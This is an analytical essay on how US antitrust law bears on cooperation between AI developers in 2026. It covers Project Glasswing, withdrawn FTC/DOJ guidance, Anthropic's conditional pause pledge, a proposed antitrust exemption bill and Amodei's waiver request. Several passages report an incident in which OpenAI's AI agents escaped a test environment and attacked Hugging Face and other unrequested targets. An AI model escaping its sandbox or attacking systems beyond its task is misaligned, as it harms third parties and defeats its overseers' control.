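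Also in April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a larger project with other companies, some of them its rivals. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find serious security flaws in widely used software, and had decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

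The launch partners Anthropic listed were the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom, Apple and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

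Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project is a joint undertaking under section 1 of the Sherman Act and could be unlawful in two ways.

Her first objection was that dozens of powerful companies would be exchanging technical data and best practices in private, which she thought could align their market behaviour and disadvantage companies outside the group.

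Singh also objects that the project could count as a joint refusal to deal, which may be illegal per se. Google can use the model to secure its browser and CrowdStrike also has access, but smaller browser makers and security firms do not. When such models become widely available, the excluded companies could be easier to attack than the partners. Singh also pointed out that the project did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle, and that Anthropic had not made clear how it decided which organisations maintained critical infrastructure.

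The refusal-to-deal objection depends on who chose the participants. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. If Anthropic chose the participants by itself, it was a supplier deciding who could use a scarce and dangerous product. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders, but gives no evidence that the partners took part in one. The analysis would differ if, for example, Google had agreed to participate only if a rival browser maker was kept out.

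Singh does not develop one point that strengthens the objection about information. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models, could learn in detail how capable Anthropic's unreleased model was. The same problem arises when two developers test each other's unreleased models. Keeping the results away from people who plan products would reduce the problem in both cases.

Anthropic later reduced the secrecy that worried Singh and widened access, which makes it harder to describe Project Glasswing as a closed club. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had changed its confidentiality policy to let participants share findings and best practices with security teams elsewhere, regulators and the public. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source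 software and safety testers, and was working towards general release once it had strong enough safeguards. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and let security and biomedical organisations apply for a version called Claude Mythos 5.2, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Singh wanted the companies to seek a business review letter. The Justice Department could then limit the information exchanged and the length of the exclusive access, and could check whether the security reasons for withholding the model were real. She doubted that those reasons should be taken on trust, because OpenAI had called GPT-2 potentially too dangerous to release and the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. She answered the objection that the procedure is too slow by pointing out that the department had issued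 several letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. At that time, the agencies had promised to answer within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

Anthropic is not known to have asked for a letter or complained that antitrust law limited Glasswing. It had wanted guidance on common safety standards in 2023, but in 2026 it went ahead with the project, which involved several of its main rivals. Glasswing was an easier case than an agreement to slow down, because the participants promised nothing about their own AI models. Still, it indicates that uncertainty about antitrust law did not stop Anthropic from working with competitors when it considered the need urgent.

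### Why the agencies withdrew their guidelines

The companies had to judge projects like these without the general guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies had withdrawn on 11 December 2024. In their joint statement, the Justice Department and FTC gave four main reasons:

- The courts had decided many important cases since 2000. The agencies cited, among others, *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled against limits on education-related benefits for college athletes.
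- The guidelines relied on older policy statements that the agencies had themselves replaced or withdrawn.
- They risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes.
- They used outdated methods of analysis and did not deal with newer developments, including artificial intelligence and pricing by algorithm.

The agencies advised businesses to read the statutes and the case law instead. They mentioned AI as a subject that the old guidelines had not covered, but did not discuss cooperation on AI safety. Nothing suggests that they meant to discourage it. They expressly kept the cybersecurity statement, the guidance most directly relevant to the Forum's information sharing.

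The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the withdrawal by three votes to two. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the majority had offered no replacement and had left businesses "grasping in the dark". Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the timing, 40 days before a new president took office. Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, defended the majority. He thought it worse to leave flawed guidance in place that businesses might mistakenly rely on, and said he looked forward to working with the new administration on a replacement.

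Frontier developers probably lost less than Holyoak's phrase suggests, because the old safe harbour's 20% limit on market share might well have excluded the largest of them anyway. They did lose official guidance, with worked examples, on how the agencies would examine a joint project. Their lawyers could still work out most of it from the cases, but at greater cost and with less confidence.

### The 2026 request for comments

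On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should contain. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, called the withdrawal of the earlier guidance a decision "made entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, said that collaborations which help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". He considered replacement guidance essential for American companies to work together lawfully.

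The agencies asked which subjects and new technologies needed guidance, and suggested joint licensing, conditional dealing with competitors, algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and labour collaborations. They also asked which legal, economic and technological developments to take into account. AI safety was not on the list, but a developer could easily have raised it under information sharing. Comments could run to 18 pages and were due by 24 April.

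Bloomberg reported the Forum members' doubts 18 days before the deadline, so the members still had an open invitation to tell the two responsible agencies exactly what they wanted to share and which rule worried them. In 2023, Anthropic had asked an agency that could not answer its question.

It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or the Forum filed a comment in the docket, ATR-2026-0001. The Forum's policy against lobbying would not necessarily have prevented it from filing, since it had responded to the White House's request for ideas in 2025. A developer may have had reason not to file, because a public comment that described an exchange with rivals and expressed doubt about its legality would have been evidence for a future plaintiff. The developer could have avoided this by describing a hypothetical project or letting an association comment on its behalf.

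Several organisations with links to the industry did ask for new guidance:

- NetChoice is a trade association for internet companies. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which belong to the Forum.
- Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z, is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and in many smaller AI companies. Its interests are mixed, because a safety standard that suits OpenAI could be a burden on a start-up.
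- ICLE, the Mercatus Center, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) are research and policy organisations. The Guardian reported in 2019 that Google had given money to CEI and to Mercatus, which the Koch family's foundations have also supported.

Because of these links, a request from one of these organisations is not independent evidence that developers face a legal barrier, though this does not make the arguments wrong.

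ICLE and Mercatus both raised cooperation between AI developers. ICLE used it as one example in a wider case for clear guidelines, and supported the example with Anthropic's sentence from 2023. That sentence showed that one company had once been uncertain about safety standards, but not what any company was holding back in 2026. Mercatus told the agencies that joint safety testing and common standards are often good for competition. If so, many projects are probably lawful already, and guidance would mainly need to confirm this.

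Both arguments support guidance, but they have different implications for the developers' complaint. ICLE's implies that uncertainty is deterring useful work, while Mercatus's implies that a company may be too cautious if it declines to join a well-designed testing project because of antitrust law. Neither organization gives an example of a specific exchange that a company called off on legal advice, which would have helped the agencies most.

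### The position in December 2026

The agencies are not known to have issued new guidelines by 5 December 2026, more than seven months after the comment deadline. On 1 July they were still revising the old ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new version should cover. On 17 November the Chamber was still asking experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies required clearer guidance.

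Enforcers had not formed a view on AI safety either. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official said in September that they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. That left the next step to the companies, which could describe a project privately to the Justice Department in a request for a business review letter. The department normally publishes these requests with its answers, so a developer's rivals and customers, and their lawyers, would eventually be able to read its proposal.

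## Reasons the companies gave for not slowing down, January to August 2026

For months before Amodei asked for antitrust relief in September 2026, executives at the leading AI companies explained why none of them would slow down alone. They usually blamed competitors, China or the lack of rules that bind everyone. If they already thought antitrust law was a serious obstacle, they would likely have said so in these explanations.

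Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so an executive who discusses their company slowing down on its own has no reason to mention antitrust law. The omission is more significant when an executive describes a joint slowdown.

### Competitors and authoritarian states

In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He argued that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was unrealistic. If one company held back, he said, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies slowed down, whether by agreement or under regulation, authoritarian countries would carry on. An antitrust exemption could let American companies hold back, but US law cannot make Chinese developers do the same.

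In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to the news site Semafor, the old policy required Anthropic to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

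The old commitment bound only Anthropic, so antitrust law was never an obstacle to it. Anthropic dropped it because of its competitors. It might have kept the commitment if they had accepted the same limit, but such an agreement between rivals carries antitrust risk.

Semafor also reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down without regulatory input. If regulators ordered every company to slow down, they would not need an agreement with one another or an antitrust exemption.

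### Anthropic's conditional pledge

On 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did so too. The statement appears in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's Anthropic Institute. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

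The essay is about recursive self-improvement, when an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened yet but might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development.

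The statement set two conditions for a slowdown. Developers needed systems for checking whether others around the world had really slowed down, and the other developers at or near the frontier had to slow down verifiably. If both were met, Favaro and Clark wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. They gave no start date or length for a pause, and no level of danger at which one would begin.

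They named four obstacles:

- **Competitors.** A slowdown might simply let the least cautious developers catch up. If one company paused alone, another would take the lead.
- **Other countries.** Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.
- **Verification.** A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could gain the lead.
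- **Missing rules.** A credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Favaro and Clark wrote about developers "agreeing to stop under the same conditions" but did not mention antitrust law or say what legal form the agreement would take. Their example of successful verification was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an agreement between the United States and Soviet governments. A pause that governments imposed by law would raise no antitrust problem, whereas a contract between Anthropic and OpenAI to stop training might be illegal per se.

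Anthropic's pledge could apply to an agreement among developers, or to each developer independently choosing to slow down after seeing that the others had. Even in the second case, the developers would need a way to check on one another, and if they built it together, they would be cooperating in a way that antitrust law makes risky. Favaro and Clark did not say whether Anthropic would want a statute, a government-sponsored agreement or a business review letter first.

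Anthropic knew that antitrust law might matter. It had asked for guidance on safety standards in 2023, and Clark was listed on the 2020 report whose appendix dealt with antitrust.

Felstead raised the missing antitrust issue in *Lawfare* on 29 June, 25 days after Anthropic published the essay. He quoted the pledge and argued that the legal difficulty comes before Favaro and Clark's questions about how to design a pause. He thought a coordinated pause might be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

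### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Also in June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that slow legislation was the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Congress can take several years to act, and he wrote that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

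Amodei did not propose a general slowdown or an agreement between companies, and he did not mention antitrust law. A government order to withhold a dangerous model would apply to the developer whether or not its competitors agreed, so his plan did not depend on an antitrust exemption.

The omission is still informative because the essay is largely a list of requests to lawmakers. Amodei asked for wage insurance, faster drug approvals, limits on government purchases of personal data, and tighter controls on chip exports, among other things. A request for antitrust guidance would have fitted this list. He accepted that AI might later need more aggressive regulation, but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He probably did not yet think the law had to prepare for an agreement between companies, even though his own company had published its conditional pledge the same month.

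The government was already delaying some models by then. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials concluded that it had similar capabilities. These delays did not stop the companies from developing new models, but they show that a government can delay competing products without any agreement between the companies.

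### The staff statement of July

On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models without stopping it. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The signatories wrote that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

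The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

The statement said that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the "governance tools" to slow down together. It did not mention antitrust law. "Governance tools" could include legal permission for companies to make an agreement, but the phrase is too broad to show that the drafters had this in mind.

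Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted their endorsements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might one day have to slow AI progress, and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs". Neither company said it needed antitrust protection to take part.

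Two signatories mentioned antitrust. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a personal capacity that "competitive dynamics and antitrust regulations" were among the things hampering coordination. None of the statement's other 69 public comments mentioned antitrust. Mowshowitz quoted Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who expected a coordinated slowdown to be difficult and to raise "a host of eg antitrust issues". Neither signatory explained which rule caused the problem or who might sue.

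Other signatories saw the obstacles differently. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination between American developers was feasible and might even be straightforward, and saw an arms race with China as the larger danger. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. A lawyer would probably have been more cautious than either of them, although designing a mechanism carries much less legal risk than agreeing to use it.

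The day after the statement came out, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported. According to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026), he supported legislation to slow development. Altman had said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. His reported remarks were about safety and the need for common rules.

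The companies could still slow parts of their own work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, noted on 1 September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some AI training. These pauses show that antitrust law allows a developer to stop and fix a problem, but not that either company would accept falling behind its competitors for long.

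### Two explanations for the silence

The executives may have left out antitrust law because they considered it a minor obstacle. The obstacles they named would have been serious even if Congress had passed an antitrust exemption in June, because an exemption would not have bound a developer in China or helped anyone detect a secret training run. Favaro and Clark described the conditions for a pause in some detail, and Amodei listed many things he wanted from lawmakers. They would probably have mentioned antitrust law if they had thought it was the main barrier.

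Antitrust law may also have started to matter only when an agreement became a real prospect. The June pledge depended on verification systems that did not exist, and the July signatories wanted tools for possible use later. Neither required a company to sign anything with a competitor. But the antitrust doubts Bloomberg reported in April concerned information that Frontier Model Forum members were already exchanging.

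The timing of Amodei's request supports this second explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in and the staff statement, pressure grew for the companies to reach an agreement themselves. In a letter on 3 September, New York state lawmakers called on frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately, with independent verification (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. By 12 September, Amodei was asking for a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

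Anthropic's June announcement does not fit this explanation well. Favaro and Clark said then that Anthropic would organise conversations on coordination in the coming months and invite other AI companies to join. Competitors could therefore have been discussing a slowdown fairly soon, yet Anthropic did not mention the legal risk, even when it endorsed the July statement, a month after Felstead's article.

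Anthropic may have considered these conversations safe because policymakers and researchers would join them and nobody would be asked to commit to anything. Its lawyers may also have preferred not to discuss the antitrust risk in public, since a future plaintiff could quote the company's doubts. If so, Anthropic's silence is weaker evidence of what it believed.

The second explanation fits the evidence better for agreements between American companies. Antitrust law does not seem to have kept any of them from slowing down between January and August, since the reasons they gave were enough to explain why they didn't. But those reasons made an agreement more attractive. A company that refuses to slow down alone, and expects Congress to take years, has little choice except to negotiate with its competitors, which is the option antitrust law restricts most.

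## OpenAI's question to Congress and the exemption proposed in the defence bill

### What OpenAI asked

Around 10 September 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether rival developers would break antitrust law by coordinating an industry-wide slowdown in frontier development. Four days later, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the same request. Anthropic's 2023 request had concerned safety standards, and the doubts Bloomberg reported in April concerned information about copying. An agreed slowdown carries far more legal risk than either.

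It is unclear which members of Congress OpenAI asked, whether it put the question in writing, and what it meant by an industry-wide slowdown. That could be a contract in which all the developers promise one another to stop training for six months, or separate contracts with a single auditor, which Felstead thought easier to defend. Without knowing what would trigger the slowdown, how long it would last or who would take part, a lawyer could not say much about the antitrust risk.

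Congress was also an odd place to send a legal question, because a senator's opinion does not bind the Justice Department, a court or a subscriber who wants to sue. There is no public sign that OpenAI instead asked the department for a business review letter, perhaps because it had no plan definite enough to review. Congress can change the law, however, so the question makes most sense as a first step towards an exemption. A bill that would create one had already been before the Senate for seven weeks.

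OpenAI's public requests that week were about regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. He said OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed the main requirements as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. Antitrust relief was not on that list, and rules like these would remove much of the need for it.

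OpenAI was therefore exploring, in the same week, two ways to achieve a common slowdown, both of which depended on Congress. Constantin reported that by 15 September, Altman was saying OpenAI would not wait for Congress.

### How the exemption reached the defence bill

In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Semafor, 17 September), Gold (2026) reported that senators had put a "narrow antitrust exemption" for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but that it was dropped during negotiations.

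Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the exemption as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. It was one of 108 amendments that senators filed on 13 July 2026, and its text is in that day's Congressional Record. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which is routine for a newly filed amendment, and the sponsor can call it up later.

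Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill, so Gold's "secured" presumably refers to an understanding among the negotiators. Senate leaders usually gather agreed changes into one package, called a manager's amendment. According to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) posted on 15 July, this package would include three proposals to limit China's access to AI chips, but much was "in flux" for the Senate's defence bill as a whole. The exemption seems to have been dropped in these negotiations rather than voted down, so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the exemption itself or whether it was lost along with other provisions.

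In June, before the Senate amendment, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered nearly the same wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. His text covered companies that coordinate to delay AI, so lawmakers had language for a joint delay before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in and before employees published "Pacing the Frontier". Executives were not mentioning antitrust law in their public explanations at the time, but someone had evidently persuaded Latta that it mattered.

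On 23 July, Schiff, Banks, Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat in the House, introduced the exemption as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

### What the exemption would allow

The exemption covers two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk, and assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. They could also coordinate to delay or limit AI, provided that they notified the Justice Department first. In both cases the conduct has to concern one of six risks, which the U.S. Senate bill defines at length:

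- A hostile state such as China, or a company it controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
- Developers or authorities lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
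- AI improves itself, or greatly helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- A model is open to unauthorised access that could lead to one of these harms or benefit a hostile state.

The last item would settle much of the doubt that Frontier Model Forum members had in April. The 2015 cybersecurity act may not cover distillation, but the bill's definition of unauthorised access expressly includes systematic questioning meant to copy a model's abilities. The item on self-improvement matches the main worry of the employees who signed the July statement. A slowdown meant to give workers time to find new jobs would not qualify for the exemption.

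Between 13 and 23 July, the sponsors widened the protection for delays. The amendment protected companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay. A plaintiff could have argued that this covered the talks but not a binding promise to delay. The separate bill removes that argument by letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit a model's release, use, development or training.

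Suppose developers A and B agree under the bill to train nothing stronger than their current models for six months, because their tests suggest that the next models could escape human control. They send a notice describing the risk and the restriction to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. They do not need the division's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long the restriction can last. The government has to keep the notice confidential, unlike a request for a business review letter.

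A subscriber could still sue. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so A and B would have to prove they qualified for it by showing that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served any other purpose. The subscriber would reply that a pause also saves both companies a great deal of money on computing power and spares them from competing with each other. A and B might well win, but only after a court had examined their motives.

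The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the delay by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Amodei had argued in January that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI if companies in democracies slowed down. A government that agreed with him could use that argument against A and B.

### Whether it was narrow

Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, called the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor", though it is strictly an exemption. The bill is narrow in the risks it lists and in its strict test of purpose. It is less narrow in the conduct it covers, because companies could agree to limit anything from the first stages of training to a product's everyday use, for as long as the risk lasted.

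The sponsors' publicity focused on China and model copying. The announcement from Banks's office did not mention delays. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) mentioned them in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, but described them as limits on "the deployment of high-risk AI models". The bill also covers training and development. Schiff's office added that companies could make these agreements through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

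A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is also misleading when it lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. The bill's sentence preserving those bans applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, and no matching sentence covers delays. If one developer agreed to stop work on models for biology while another stopped work on models for hacking, they would in some sense be dividing up a market. Their protection would depend on proving that safety was the exclusive purpose.

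### Who supported it

Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office named. John Connell, a Google vice president, welcomed "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. He did not mention delays. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from the list is weak evidence that they did not want the bill, since companies can also work through trade associations. Two such associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Association for Competitive Technology, endorsed it.

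Most of the other supporters were policy and safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Gail Slater, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division until earlier that year, acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can harm competition. She thought the bill limited that risk while letting companies coordinate their defences against foreign adversaries. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill on the grounds that developers could no longer use antitrust law as an "excuse for staying silent".

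The fullest account of how antitrust law discourages cooperation is the Just Security article, which was written by supporters of the bill. Tim Schnabel, who co-wrote it, heads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill. The article argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. The problem may be worse for small companies, because a legal review takes a larger share of their time and money.

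This account is plausible, and it would explain why outsiders cannot point to a cancelled project, since the lawyers stop the contact before a project begins. But nobody can check what the unnamed employees said, and they were talking about security work. Their remarks are not evidence that antitrust law was preventing a slowdown the companies otherwise wanted.

### Congress after September

The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). The House version is H.R. 9914. There is no sign that either chamber had passed it by 5 December.

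Political conditions worsened after OpenAI's question became public. On 15 September, two Senate Republicans criticised the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026), a post on a blog clearly hostile to the idea. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election.

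The defence bill was still a possible route for the exemption. DiMolfetta reported that banks and utilities were asking Congress in early November to use the bill to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act. Schiff's office said the AI exemption "tracks" that act, so the two would fit together in one bill. There is no public sign that the sponsors had got the exemption back into the defence bill by 5 December.

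### The approaches to federal regulators

In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to the headline, the administration criticized the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to make it hard for newcomers to compete with them.

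Law360 called the exemption the companies wanted "broad", while Semafor had called the one in the defence bill "narrow". The two reports may describe different requests, since a company could support the senators' text in July and want more by October. The two outlets may also have judged breadth by different standards. "Broad" fits an exemption that covers a slowdown of the whole industry, and "narrow" fits one that applies only to listed risks and requires notice and proof. The companies are not known to have published the wording they wanted, so the senators' text is the best available guide to what an exemption would have said.

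Regulators could not have granted the exemption, because their letters and guidance do not bind states or private plaintiffs. The closest alternative the executive branch could offer was a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. That would have required the administration to sponsor the slowdown, which was unlikely if the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

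### Antitrust clauses in other proposals

The other major AI proposals of 2026 mostly rely on the government to restrain developers, so they have less need for an exemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broad draft law published in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have provided some antitrust protection by extending the 2015 cybersecurity act until 2035, according to a report republished by ArcaMax. That would have helped companies that share information about cyberattacks, but not companies that agree on a delay.

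The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a bill for audits and transparency reports. Its supporters introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the separate exemption bill, which Trahan and Obernolte cosponsored. They apparently saw protection for cooperation as a companion to regulation and were content to keep it in its own bill.

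Two later proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models. It is unclear whether either would also protect developers that want to cooperate before the government acts.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, about a month after Amodei, its chief executive, publicly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the draft put the company on the defensive. Critics mainly complained that its safety controls were too weak. The draft would be the most revealing source because it shows what the company asked for in statutory language, but it is unclear whether it included an antitrust clause. If it did not, Anthropic left out the relief Amodei had just requested.

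## Dario Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, two days after Wired reported OpenAI's question to Congress, Amodei asked the US government for antitrust relief in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on his website. He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, although in January he had called a substantial slowdown unrealistic.

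Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

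Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He did not want to halt training. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but in 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### The three steps

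The plan has three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access to the company like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
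3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving independent evaluators access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. It needed no permission to do this, because letting METR into its offices involved no agreement with a competitor. According to Constantin, Anthropic offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. By mid-October it had given six METR staff this kind of access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*.

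Coordination with authoritarian governments is a matter of diplomacy and raises no antitrust problem for the companies.

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between developers would be "legally challenging, and will require government support". The legal risk varies because this step includes both common safety standards, which carry little risk if they only govern testing, and limits on progress, which carry a great deal.

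Amodei argued in the essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the main attraction of acting together, since no company falls behind if all of them slow down. But the argument would make such an agreement harder to defend, because antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of arrangement. The threat of being overtaken by a competitor protects customers from a slow or complacent supplier, and the agreement would remove that threat.

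Amodei also described Anthropic's long-standing aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". That kind of competition fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers*, but by September Amodei no longer thought it was enough.

### What the waiver would cover

Constantin reported that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without the talks themselves creating legal trouble. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wanted the waiver for certain safety conversations and thought government mediation would help.

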